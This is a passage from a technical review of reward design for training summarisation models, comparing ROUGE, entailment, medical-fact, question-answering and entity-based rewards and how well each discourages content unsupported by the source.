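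The mean ROUGE figures for the Chikungunya article illustrate the calculation. Picking sentence 13 first earns 54.5 points, adding sentence 0 earns 3.0 more, and adding sentence 11 earns another 1.8. Adding sentence 3 instead of sentence 11 would lose 3.3 points. The step rewards add up to the extract's final score, so training favours adding a sentence only when that is likely to improve the summary as a whole.

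Later extractors often replaced policy gradients with direct comparisons between candidate summaries, a change Kwon and Lee (2025) describe in *OrderSum*. One model proposes several extracts, and a second learns numerical representations that place extracts with higher ROUGE closer to the source. When the system summarises a new article, it picks the extract closest to the source. Because ROUGE measures overlap with a reference summary, the second model learns closeness from the reference rather than from a check against the source. Kwon and Lee's system also compares different orders of the same sentences, because what a phrase such as "despite this" refers to depends on the sentence before it.

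*LexLattice*, by Rittikar and Ramanna (2026), still uses the original kind of reward. It selects paragraphs from European Union legal acts, and its reinforcement stage maximises the mean of three ROUGE scores, much as BanditSum does. Rittikar and Ramanna chose extraction because readers can trace copied text to the exact article of the law, so copying, not the reward, protects against invented content. Reinforcement learning raised ROUGE-1 only from 54.81 to 54.96 on English acts and lowered it from 58.75 to 58.62 on French acts. The model had already learned by imitation from paragraphs chosen for their joint ROUGE score, which probably left little for the reward to add.

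## Does a reward for matching a reference discourage unsupported content?

A reward for matching a reference summary discourages unsupported content only to the extent that the reference avoids it. The rewards used to train Refresh, BanditSum, and Chen and Bansal's select-and-rewrite system did not measure whether the source supported the summary. Refresh and BanditSum avoided inventing sentences only because they copied them from the source.

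Chen and Bansal's system lacked this protection, because its frozen rewriter could introduce errors that the reward couldn't correct. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) measured how often this system and two others made such errors. Nine crowdworkers compared each summary with its CNN/DailyMail article, and a summary counted as incorrect if any of its sentences contradicted the article or added to it.

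| System | Incorrect summaries (of 100) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| See and colleagues | 8 | 39.49 |
| Chen and Bansal | 26 | 40.88 |
| Gehrmann and colleagues | 25 | 41.52 |

One article said that new police cadets in New York could be taking certain courses *if* a federal judge approved revised training materials. The summary from Chen and Bansal's system dropped the "if" and said a judge had approved them. Of the three systems compared, the two with the higher ROUGE scores made about three times as many errors as the other. Falke and colleagues attribute this to heavier rewording. Because the systems differ in design, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

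A better reward did not fix the rewriter's errors, because it trained only the extractor. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) replaced ROUGE in Chen and Bansal's system with a reward learned from human ratings that uses the source instead of a reference. People rated the new version's summary higher for 75% of 20 articles, and the original system's higher for 15%. However, rewritten summaries still contradicted their sources. One article reported that the boxer Mayweather had been late for a workout and that his opponent Pacquiao had promised to be on time, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

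### How overlap can favour an unsupported word

An overlap reward can also favour unsupported content directly. Take this source and reference:

- Source: "The bakery on Mill Street closed on Monday after a fire."
- Reference: "A family bakery closed after a fire on Monday."

Nothing in the source indicates that a family runs the bakery. The person who wrote the reference may have known it, but a model given only the source has no basis for stating it. The table gives the ROUGE-1 F1 of five possible summaries.

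| Summary | Supported by the source | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| The bakery closed after a fire on Monday | Yes | 0.82 |
| A bakery closed after a fire on Monday | Yes | 0.94 |
| A family bakery closed after a fire on Monday | No | 1.00 |
| A popular bakery closed after a fire on Monday | No | 0.89 |
| A family bakery closed after a flood on Monday | No | 0.89 |

The first summary is faithful but scores lowest, below even the last summary, which adds one unsupported detail and contradicts the source on another. Two-thirds of the first summary's distance from a perfect score comes from starting with "The" instead of "A", which doesn't affect faithfulness, and the remaining 0.06 comes from leaving out "family".

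Suppose a policy produces the first and third summaries equally often, and the baseline is their average reward, 0.91. The faithful summary's reward is then 0.09 below the baseline, so training makes that summary less probable. The reward penalises "popular" only because the reference lacks that word.

A model can't know which unsupported words a particular reference will contain, but it can learn which ones are common. Let $m$ be the number of words that the summary shares with the reference, and let $a$ and $b$ be the lengths of the two texts. The F1 score is then $2m/(a+b)$. If the model adds a word that has probability $q$ of matching another word in the reference, the expected score becomes

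$$
\frac{2(m+q)}{a+b+1}
$$

This is higher than before whenever

$$
q > \frac{m}{a+b} = \frac{F_1}{2}
$$

So a guess raises the expected reward if its chance of matching is more than half the current score. Adding "family" to the second summary in the table raises it only if the chance is above 47%. At an F1 of 0.38, which is closer to what summarisers achieve on real news, the threshold falls to 19%, so a guess with a 20% chance of matching still raises the expected reward slightly. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the source supports the word. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L also depend on word order, so their thresholds differ.

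Refresh had no way to add words, but a model that writes its own summaries can respond to this incentive.

### Unsupported content in real reference summaries

References with details like "family" are common in XSum, where each reference is the opening sentence of a BBC article and the source is the rest of the article. Journalists often give a name, date or job title in the opening sentence and don't repeat it later.

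In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked three trained annotators to check each reference for 500 XSum articles. A reference counted as unfaithful only if all three marked at least one word in common as unsupported. By this cautious standard, 76.9% of the references were unfaithful. Later papers often round the faithful share, 23.1%, to 20%. Information that was not in the source appeared in 73.1% of references, and misused information from the source appeared in 7.4%.

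Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) got nearly the same result with a different method in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. Three raters judged whether the source supported each of 100 references, and had to answer "no" if the reference deviated even slightly. They answered "yes" in 23.6% of their judgments, a lower rate than for any model's summaries in the same test. Roit and colleagues conclude that these references are poorly suited as a standard of faithfulness for ROUGE and similar measures.

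The references' additions are presumably true, since the journalists knew the story, but a model that learns to add details doesn't have that knowledge. Maynez and colleagues also checked four summarisers trained on XSum by imitation, and found unsupported content in 73% to 79% of their summaries. For the most faithful of the four, annotators with access to Wikipedia and Google could confirm only about a tenth of the unfaithful summaries as true.

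Another summariser, based on the language model GPT, wrote about Zac Goldsmith's campaign to become mayor of London. Like the reference, it correctly added that the election was in 2016, although the source did not give the year. In the same sentence, it called him "Zac Goldwin" and described him as a Conservative MP seeking to become Labour's candidate.

These systems learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a ROUGE reward. But such a reward would use the same references and count the same additions as matches. XSum is also an extreme case, since the references in CNN/DailyMail stay much closer to the wording of their articles.

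ROUGE is weakly related to faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues compared several automatic scores with the annotators' judgments using rank correlation, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for perfect agreement. The three ROUGE scores had correlations of 0.16 to 0.20 with faithfulness and 0.10 to 0.13 with factuality. A classifier that estimated whether the source entailed the summary had a correlation of 0.43 with faithfulness, even though it was trained on pairs of single sentences.

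### When matching the reference helps

In a field where references are more reliable, an overlap reward can reduce errors considerably. In *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019) trained a model to summarise the findings in chest X-ray reports from two hospital systems. A program identified the medical conditions reported as present in each generated summary and in the radiologist's summary, and the agreement between the two lists gave a factual F1 score.

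| Training | Factual F1, Stanford | Factual F1, Rhode Island |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imitation only | 55.9 | 69.3 |
| With a ROUGE-L reward | 63.2 | 73.3 |
| With a reward for agreement on conditions | 65.9 | 75.4 |

The ROUGE reward alone achieved roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain from the reward designed for correctness. This is probably because radiologists' summaries cover a limited range of facts and mostly restate the findings, so a summary that matches more of their words also tends to report the right conditions. But the factual score, like ROUGE, compares the summary with the reference, so it can show whether the model added fewer unsupported details only where the reference is a good guide to the findings.

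In this setting, a summary with a dangerous error can still score higher on overlap than a correct one. One radiologist wrote that a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, "is seen". A summary stating that there was no pneumothorax had a ROUGE-L of 0.77 because the rest of its wording matched the radiologist's, while a correct summary with different wording scored 0.44.

### Copied sentences can still mislead

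If the early extractive systems avoided inventing content because they copied, their faithfulness depends on how well copying preserves meaning. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) tested this in *Extractive is not Faithful* with 16 extractive systems, including Refresh, BanditSum and Chen and Bansal's extractor without the rewriter. Each system summarised the same 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Two annotators independently labelled each of the 1,600 extracts, then discussed most of their disagreements. They found at least one of five kinds of problem in 484 extracts, or 30.3%.

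Four of the five problems occur in extracts from an article about Mount Everest. The article first says that most climbers who attempt the summit fail. It continues, "But they do leave their trash", and then says "That's why" a team from the Indian army plans to climb the mountain and collect waste. It later says that more than 200 people have died trying to reach the peak.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example | Extracts affected |
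|---|---|---|---:|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "that" or "they" refers to something different than in the source | "That's why" the army team will collect waste, straight after the sentence about climbers failing | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word has no clear referent | An extract opens with "That's why" | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or sentence fragment attaches to the wrong text | "More than 200 climbers have died", followed by "to clean up the trash" | 1.1% |
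| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or fragment lacks the text it needs | An extract opens with "But they do leave their trash" | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | The selection gives a false impression in some other way | The steak contest described below | 4.9% |

The steak contest pitted teams of football players and wrestlers against a 124-pound woman, who beat them easily. One extract included the football players and wrestlers, the line that the contest "wasn't even close" and, at the end, the 13 pounds of steak. It left out the woman, so a reader would assume that one of the teams had won. Whether an extract misleads in this way is partly a matter of opinion, so Zhang, Wan and Bansal counted an extract as misleading only when both annotators judged it to be.

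Most of these extracts would pass a strict test of entailment, so a definition of unsupported content based on entailment misses most of the problems the annotators found. Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse give an extract a meaning that the source does not entail, and those two problems affected at most 81 of the 1,600 extracts, or about 5%. The other three problems leave the extract formally entailed but open to misreading. If a source reads "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple", the extract "He eats an apple" is true of John, but a reader might think it refers to Jack.

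The count also depends on how people read an extract. Zhang, Wan and Bansal treat it as continuous text and acknowledge that others might read each sentence separately. Reading the sentences separately would remove false connections between them but leave more pronouns without a referent.

### Why the highest-scoring extracts had the most problems

The study included two oracle methods, which look for the extract with the highest ROUGE. One picks whole sentences, and the other picks sentence fragments. The next table shows the average number of problem types per extract for the oracle methods, the systems trained by reinforcement learning, and the first three sentences of the article. Refresh's average of 0.36 means that at most 36 of its 100 extracts had a problem.

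| Method | Problem types per extract |
|---|---:|
| Oracle, sentence fragments | 1.04 |
| Oracle, whole sentences | 0.63 |
| Refresh | 0.36 |
| BanditSum | 0.28 |
| Chen and Bansal's extractor | 0.27 |
| Zhong and colleagues' extractor, based on the language model BERT | 0.25 |
| First three sentences | 0.05 |

Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have made much difference. Four extractors that learned from references without reinforcement learning scored between 0.22 and 0.30. With 100 articles per system, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

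The gap between the oracles and the opening sentences is much larger, mostly because of where the sentences appear in the article. A journalist writes the first three sentences to be read in order with nothing before them, so their pronouns and linking words nearly always make sense. The best matches for the highlights often come from the middle of the article, where sentences rely on earlier ones. The fragment oracle can also join pieces of different sentences into a false statement.

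The article about the Chikungunya virus shows how little ROUGE penalises an extract for omitting the sentence that explains a reference. The fifth-best extract that Narayan and colleagues list, sentences 1 and 13, begins, "It's the state's first reported case of the virus", without naming the state. Adding sentence 0, which names North Carolina, raises the score only from 56.6 to 57.1. The third-best extract, sentences 11 and 13, begins with "Other states have also reported cases", so the reader can't tell which state "other" excludes. Both extracts were on Refresh's training list, so two of the five targets for this article had an incomplete coreference.

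If a system like Refresh got better at raising its reward, its extracts would be more like the oracle's and might well have more of these problems. The evidence across real systems is weaker. Across all 16 methods, higher ROUGE-2 scores went with more problems, with a correlation of 0.71, but that figure depends heavily on the two oracles. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the methods, is close to zero and slightly negative, at −0.14.

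### Detecting misleading extracts with ExtEval

Automatic checkers designed for abstractive summaries are poor at finding these problems, partly because they check one sentence at a time. The training data for one such checker, FactCC, included copied source sentences as examples of faithful text. FactCC gave Refresh's extracts an average score of 0.93 out of 1.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal therefore built ExtEval, which compares an extract with its source in four ways and adds up the results:

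- A language tool groups the words that refer to the same person or thing, once in the source and once in the extract. If a word belongs to different groups in the two texts, ExtEval reports an incorrect coreference.
- If a group in the extract starts with a pronoun or a phrase such as "the man", and the source had introduced that person or thing earlier, ExtEval reports an incomplete coreference.
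- If a sentence contains a linking word such as "but" or "however" and the extract omits the neighbouring sentence it needs, ExtEval reports a discourse problem. It also looks for fragments separated from the rest of their sentence, but can't tell incorrect discourse from incomplete discourse.
- ExtEval estimates how positive or negative each text is and adds the difference, as a rough sign of biased selection.

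ExtEval's scores correlated at 0.54 with the number of problem types that annotators found in each extract. The best existing measure, which compares word meanings in the extract and the source, reached 0.37, and ROUGE-2 had almost no correlation.

ExtEval still misses many errors. It flagged 32 coreferences as incorrect, and 28 of them were, but the annotators had marked 60. Its bias measure had a correlation of only 0.14 with the annotators' judgments of misleading selection. Zhang, Wan and Bansal suggest using ExtEval to find passages that an editor or a program could repair. A simple program corrected 16 of the 28 real errors by replacing the unclear word with the source's first mention of the same person or thing.

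## Which signals can tell a model that its summary goes beyond the source?

From 2018, researchers tried to replace word overlap with rewards that depend on what a summary states. These rewards used entailment, extracted facts, questions and answers, or the names and numbers in the text. Most still compared the summary with the human-written reference, so they accepted whatever the reference added to the source and could penalise supported statements that the reference left out.

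### Entailment from the reference

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used an entailment classifier as a reward for an abstractive summariser. The classifier had learned from pairs of short texts, and it judged 74.5% of new pairs correctly. For a summary with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and a reference $y^*$, the reward is

$$
r = \frac{n}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p(y^* \vDash s_i)
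$$

where $p$ is the classifier's probability that the reference entails the sentence, and $n$ and $m$ are the lengths of the summary and the reference in tokens.

Pasunuru and Bansal reasoned that the source entails the reference, so anything the reference entails must also follow from the source. They tried using the whole source instead of the reference, but this worked less well, probably because the classifier had learned only from short texts. Later researchers trained summarisers on entailment from the source.

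The argument fails when the reference is unfaithful. In the earlier example, the reference reads "A family bakery closed after a fire on Monday", but the source never mentions a family. The reference entails "A family bakery closed", so a perfect classifier would give this unsupported sentence the highest score. It would give a low score to "The bakery is on Mill Street", which the source supports but the reference omits. The reward still improves on ROUGE when a single wrong word makes a sentence false. "A family bakery closed after a flood on Monday" had a ROUGE-1 of 0.89, but its entailment score should be close to zero.

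The factor $n/m$ is there because very short sentences received misleadingly high entailment scores. It also weakens the penalty for unsupported content. If every sentence has the same length $\ell$, then $n = k\ell$ and the reward becomes

$$
r = \frac{\ell}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p(y^* \vDash s_i)
$$

This reward is a sum of probabilities, so adding a sentence can never lower it, even if the classifier is certain that the sentence is unsupported. Only a second reward that penalises length can discourage padding.

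Pasunuru and Bansal's second reward was a form of ROUGE-L that gives important words more weight. A separate network, trained on words that people had marked as answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, estimated each word's importance. Precision is the weight of the matched words divided by the weight of all words in the summary. Recall divides by the weight of all words in the reference instead.

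Suppose that content words have a weight of 1 and words such as "the" and "on" have a weight of 0.1. This weighting lowers the pointless penalty for starting the bakery summary with "The" instead of "A" from 0.12 to 0.02. But it raises the penalty for leaving out the unsupported word "family" from 0.06 to 0.10. The extra weight on content words helps when the reference is faithful. For example, it raises the penalty for the wrong year in the vaccine summary from 0.12 to 0.15.

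### Self-critical training and mixed rewards

Pasunuru and Bansal trained their summariser with self-critical training, a form of REINFORCE that Steven Rennie and colleagues had developed for image captions. For each source, the model samples one summary from its probabilities and writes a second by taking the most probable token at every step. The second summary's reward is the baseline $b$, the same idea as BanditSum's baseline for extracts. The method needs no critic network, but the model has to generate a second summary for every source.

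Training on two rewards usually means adding them together, which requires choosing a weight for each. Pasunuru and Bansal instead alternated between them, using one reward for one small batch of examples and the other for the next. This avoids setting those weights by hand but doesn't make the rewards equally influential because, other things being equal, the reward that differs more between the two summaries being compared produces larger updates. Every update also trained the model partly to imitate the reference summary, to keep its summaries readable.

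| Training on CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-1 | Entailment score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imitation only | 39.41 | 27.2% |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.99 | 28.2% |
| Entailment reward | 39.53 | 29.0% |
| Weighted ROUGE and entailment | 40.43 | – |

The entailment score comes from the same classifier as the reward, with the reference as the premise. Ordinary ROUGE training produced more than half of the gain. People comparing 100 pairs of summaries preferred the combined system to See and colleagues' for relevance by 55 to 34. As in Chen and Bansal's study, relevance combined several qualities, so the preference can't show how much unsupported content decreased.

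In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization*, Fu, Xiong and Dong (2022) used a reward that combined ROUGE-L with measures of new wording, overlap with the article and length, and learned the weight of each component from the reference summaries. A component's weight rose when the references scored higher on it than the model's summaries did, and fell when they scored lower. With a small model on CNN/DailyMail, this gave a ROUGE-1 of 44.6, compared with 43.4 for equal weights.

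It also made the model reword far more. The score for word sequences absent from the article rose from 14 under imitation to 59, compared with 78 for the references. Fu and colleagues also report better factuality, but none of the four components checks whether the source supports the new wording. On a dataset like XSum, a model that learned to resemble the references this closely could also learn their unsupported additions.

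### Extracted facts in radiology

Zhang and colleagues' reward for chest X-ray summaries uses the same lists of medical conditions as their factual F1 score. If $\hat{v}_i$ and $v_i$ record whether the generated summary and the radiologist's summary report condition $i$ as present, the reward is the share of the $m$ conditions on which they agree:

$$
r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\hat{v}_i = v_i]
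$$

Inventing a condition and missing one carry the same penalty. Comparing the summary directly with its source, the findings section, would have been less reliable because the program that extracts the conditions was less accurate on that section.

A summary can contain a serious error and still score well because it agrees with the radiologist's summary about which conditions are absent. In one report, the findings said that disease seen earlier in the right lung was "no longer evident", and the radiologist reported no acute abnormality. The model trained only by imitation reported the disease as current, but its summary still scored 0.75.

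Zhang and colleagues used self-critical training and combined this reward with ROUGE-L and a small amount of imitation. On the Stanford reports, the combination reached a factual F1 of 64.5, about midway between the scores for each reward alone, and kept nearly all of the ROUGE gain.

Two radiologists then compared the combined system's summaries of 50 Stanford reports with those of the imitation model and with the original human summaries. They judged the summaries against the source, the full findings, without knowing which was which.

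| Combined system compared with | Quality | Better | Tie | Worse |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation model | Correct and complete | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| Imitation model | Fluent | 7% | 60% | 33% |
| Radiologist's summary | Correct and complete | 23% | 49% | 28% |

This is good evidence that a reward based on references can improve summaries when the references are reliable. It doesn't isolate the effect of the fact reward, because the radiologists saw no summaries from the model trained on ROUGE alone. Some of the gain may also come from more complete summaries. The imitation model wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its summaries of a separate set of Stanford reports, compared with 24% for the combined system and 17% for radiologists.

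The list of conditions leaves out much of what a summary can get wrong, such as how severe a condition is or which lung it affects. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) compares reports in more detail. Its model wrote reports directly from X-ray images, so there was no source text to check against. A second model, trained on 500 reports annotated by radiologists, marked each body part and observation in the generated report and the reference report, and labelled each observation as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. The simplest version of the reward, named RadGraph after the annotated reports, is the F1 score between the two sets of labelled terms.

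Suppose the reference is "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." It has five labelled terms: "small", "left", "pleural", "effusion" and "pneumothorax", the last labelled absent. A report with the text "Left pleural effusion. Pneumothorax." has four terms, and three match the reference. "Pneumothorax" doesn't match because its label is wrong. The report's F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. Leaving out the pneumothorax would raise it to 6/8, or 0.75, so the report scores lower with the false claim than without it.

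Two versions of the reward also covered relations, such as where an observation is located. The strict version gave credit only if the type of relation and both terms matched the reference. The looser version compared only whether each term had any relation, and it worked better. On five common conditions, the model trained with the looser reward reached an F1 of 62.2, compared with 51.4 for the strict reward and 44.8 for imitation. Only 20.4% of the relations generated by the strictly trained model were fully correct, and the strict reward gave no credit for nearly correct ones.

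Delbrouck and colleagues warn that a reward for terms alone encourages ungrammatical strings of medical words, so they added a reward for similarity of meaning and a little imitation. Even so, the model with the looser reward never correctly reported an uncertain observation. It turned 30% of the words that the references marked as uncertain into definite findings or denials. Reporting a possible pneumonia as definite goes beyond the evidence, even though it names the right disease.

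### Questions and answers

A question-answering reward tests whether a reader could learn particular facts from the summary. In *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards*, Arumae and Liu (2018) turned each human-written summary into fill-in-the-blank questions. For the bakery example, one question could be "A family bakery closed after a ___ on Monday", with the answer "fire". The reward was higher if the extracted sentences helped to answer the questions and shared words with the human-written summary.

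Arumae and Liu extended the method in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (2019), where the reward also covered fluency and length. Like BanditSum, their system sampled extracts and needed no sentence labels.

Questions drawn from the reference can detect what a summary omits but not what it adds. An unsupported sentence doesn't lower the reward if the correct answers are still easy to find. The question "A ___ bakery closed after a fire on Monday" would even reward the answer "family" when the source doesn't support it. This matters little for an extractor, which can only copy, but in 2021 Chulaka Gunasekara and colleagues applied question-answering rewards to abstractive summarisers, which can add content that isn't in the source.

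To detect additions, a program has to write the questions from the generated summary and answer them from the source. If the source gives a different answer, or none, the summary probably goes beyond it. FEQA, a checker that Esin Durmus and colleagues built in 2020, compares answers in this way. Such a checker misses any statement it writes no question about.

*MaxIM* (2026) trains a model to update its summary as it reads a long document or conversation. Its reward measures factual grounding separately from how well the summary serves a later task.

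### Penalties for single entities

The rewards above give the whole summary one score. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) instead gave each token its own reward. They focused on entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers, and trained their model on XSum.

Their classifier, EntFA, estimates whether an entity is true from two probabilities. Let $e$ be the entity, $c$ the rest of the summary and $x$ the source:

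$$
p_{\text{prior}} = p(e \mid c), \qquad p_{\text{posterior}} = p(e \mid c, x)
$$

EntFA uses two language models to estimate how probable an entity is, one without the source and one with it. If the entity is wrong, using the source should raise its probability little, if at all. EntFA also checks whether the entity appears in the source, then classifies it using the 20 most similar entities in a set labelled by people.

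Cao and colleagues applied EntFA to every entity in the reference summaries before training. This is offline reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from existing texts instead of its own samples. Each token $y_t$ receives the reward

$$
r_t =
\begin{cases}
-\lambda & \text{if } y_t \text{ belongs to a non-factual entity} \\
p_{\text{imitation}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
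$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty and $p_{\text{imitation}}$ is the probability from a model trained by imitation. The update for a token uses the return $Q_t$, which is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the summary:

$$
\pi_\theta(y_t)\, Q_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t) = Q_t\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y_t)
$$

The extra factor $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ on the left partly corrects for the model not having written the text itself. It also makes negative rewards on fixed examples less risky, because their effect weakens as the token's probability falls.

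Because the return includes later rewards, a small penalty may not be enough. Suppose that five ordinary tokens follow a false one-token entity, each with a reward of 0.5. With a penalty of 2, the entity's return is $-2 + 2.5 = 0.5$, so training still makes the false entity more probable. With a penalty of 4, the return is −1.5. The larger penalty also removed more false entities in Cao and colleagues' experiments:

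| Training on XSum | ROUGE-1 | Entities absent from source | Entities classed as factual | DAE score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation | 45.1 | 42.0% | 82.8% | 34.6 |
| Offline rewards, no penalty | 45.8 | 43.2% | 82.8% | 33.3 |
| Penalty of 2 | 44.6 | 37.2% | 90.1% | 37.3 |
| Penalty of 4 | 43.0 | 32.8% | 92.5% | 40.8 |

EntFA both supplied the training signal and measured the share of factual entities, so that column probably overstates the improvement. Scores also rose on DAE, a separate checker that tests whether the source supports the grammatical links between the summary's words. A lower ROUGE-1 is expected because XSum's references contain many unsupported details.

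### Penalising the unsupported or only the false

Cao and colleagues penalised false entities but not true ones missing from the source. One XSum article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and a summary by the language model BART called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The title and first name were correct and helped readers who didn't know who he was.

Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 entities in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles and found that the source supported 67.7% of them. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm, and 1.9% misused information from the source. About half of the unsupported entities were true.

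Maynez and colleagues had confirmed only about a tenth of unfaithful summaries as true. Part of the difference comes from counting whole summaries, since one false detail makes a summary false however many true details it adds. The two studies also examined different models.

A designer therefore has to choose whether to penalise a statement $s$ whenever the source $D$ does not entail it, or only when $D$ and world knowledge $E$ together do not entail it. Only the first rule penalises Juncker's title.

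Cao and colleagues justify the second rule by arguing that background helps readers understand the summary. Their reward worked as intended here. With a penalty of 4, fewer entities were absent from the source, but the share that EntFA classed as true additions rose slightly, from 21.4% to 22.4%.

The second rule is harder to automate. Checking whether an entity appears in the source identified unsupported entities with 92.9% accuracy, close to EntFA's 93.1%. The same check was only 81.3% accurate at judging whether an entity was true, compared with 91.0% for EntFA. When EntFA sorted entities into supported, true but unsupported, and false, it identified only 56% of the false ones. A reward that relies on it would leave many false entities unpenalised.

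True additions can also go out of date. Cao and colleagues found evidence that BART had learned many of them from other articles in the XSum training set. Juncker left office in 2019, so a model that learned his title from older articles could wrongly use it in a summary of a newer one. The first rule avoids this problem and lets readers trace every statement to the source. It is the better choice when people have to rely on the summary instead of the source, as in medicine or law. An application that needs background could add it separately and label it.

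When there is no source document, only the second rule makes sense. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains a language model to write long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. Small classifiers find entities that may be invented, and the reward depends on how the model responds to them.

### The Entity Hallucination Index

A more recent entity reward uses the reference to decide which additions are acceptable. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index*, trained the language model Flan-T5-Large on meeting transcripts with REINFORCE. Despite its name, the index is higher for better summaries:

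$$
\text{EHI} = \frac{e^{PH} + e^{EF}}{e^{PH} + e^{EF} + e^{NH} + e^{OF} + e^{LF}}
$$

The same researchers published formulas for the five terms a year later, in Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*. If $I$, $R$ and $G$ are the sets of entities in the source, the reference and the generated summary, the two terms that raise the index are

$$
PH = \frac{2|R \cap G|}{|R| + |G|}, \qquad EF = \frac{3|I \cap R \cap G|}{|I| + |R| + |G|}
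$$

$PH$ stands for "positive hallucination", but it measures all overlap with the reference, whether or not the source contains the entity. $EF$ covers entities found in all three texts. Among the terms that lower the index, $NH$ is the share of the summary's entities found in neither the source nor the reference. The other two are meant to penalise a poor choice of entities:

$$
OF = \frac{2|I \cap G|}{|I| + |G|}, \qquad LF = \frac{|R| - |I \cap R| + |I \cap R \cap G|}{|R| + |G|}
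$$

By these formulas, both of these penalties increase when a summary includes an entity that the source and the reference share. The effect is clear for a source with ten entities, a reference with two and a summary with two:

| Where the summary's two entities appear | EHI |
|---|---:|
| Source and reference | 0.51 |
| Reference only | 0.50 |
| Source only | 0.37 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

The index correctly gives invented entities the lowest scores. But it hardly distinguishes supported from unsupported entities when the reference contains them, and it scores supported entities much lower when the reference omits them.

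Katwe and colleagues report that the index ranged from 0.0 to about 0.55 before training and from 0.3 to 0.6 after it. Under the 2026 formulas, the index cannot fall below about 0.20, so the earlier calculation must have been different. In one sample, the trained model no longer mentioned IBM, which did not appear in the transcript. The paper has no human ratings of faithfulness, so the evidence for fewer invented entities comes mainly from the score that training was designed to raise.

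Results were less encouraging in an outside evaluation, a competition on writing meeting minutes described in *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (Shinde, Besacier and colleagues, 2025). Katwe and colleagues entered summarisers trained with the index. On English project meetings, the entries averaged between 36 and 78 words, compared with 429 for the human minutes. GPT-4 gave the best entry 1.08 out of 5 for covering the main topics, and gave its own minutes 3.67. The entries did better on European Parliament sessions, where the best scored 2.96.

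These results can't show that the reward made the minutes worse, because the organisers did not test the same small models without it. GPT-4's ratings are also weak evidence of quality, because their correlation with human ratings of earlier minutes was only 0.17. But minutes this short leave out most of a meeting, and a score for entities alone may not reveal that omission.

The 2026 index covers relations and quantities as well as entities, and Katwe and colleagues suggest using it as a reward. Reinforcement learning needs a score that can tell individual summaries apart, but across 1,600 summaries, the correlation with human ratings of consistency with the source was 0.06 for the entity index and 0.08 for the combined index. MiniCheck, which checks a summary against the source without using a reference summary, reached 0.38.

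### Comparison of the designs

| Reward | Compares the summary with | Unit it scores | Unsupported content it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (Pasunuru and Bansal) | Reference | Sentence | Additions that the reference shares, and padding |
| Weighted ROUGE (Pasunuru and Bansal) | Reference | Important word | Additions that the reference shares, and correct words in false statements |
| Medical conditions (Zhang and colleagues) | Reference | Condition | Wrong severity or location, and conditions not on the list |
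| RadGraph, looser version (Delbrouck and colleagues) | Reference | Labelled term | Correct terms with the wrong relation between them |
| Fill-in-the-blank questions (Arumae and Liu) | Reference | Answer | Additions that leave the answers easy to find |
| Entity penalties (Cao and colleagues) | Source and learned knowledge | Token | True additions, by design, and errors that involve no entity |
| Entity Hallucination Index (Katwe and colleagues) | Source and reference | Entity | Additions that the reference shares, and false statements about correct entities |

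## What did training against an entailment reward achieve?

In the main experiment on XSum, training against an entailment reward raised the share of summaries that people judged fully supported from 27.3% to 56.6%. It also made the summaries about a fifth shorter.

Roit and colleagues ran this experiment at Google Research. Pasunuru and Bansal's entailment reward had worked less well when summaries were compared with whole sources than with references. Roit and colleagues used a much stronger classifier, an 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5. It was trained on ANLI, a collection of text pairs that people wrote to fool earlier classifiers. Given an article and a summary, the classifier outputs "1" if the article entails the summary and "0" if not. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "1".

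### The reward and the KL penalty

For a source $x$ and a summary $y$ of $T$ tokens, the reward at token $t$ has two parts:

$$
r_t = (1-\alpha)\, r_t^{\text{entail}} + \alpha\, r_t^{\text{KL}}
$$

$$
r_t^{\text{entail}} =
\begin{cases}
\log p(x \vDash y) & \text{if } t = T \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
\qquad
r_t^{\text{KL}} = \log \frac{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}
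$$

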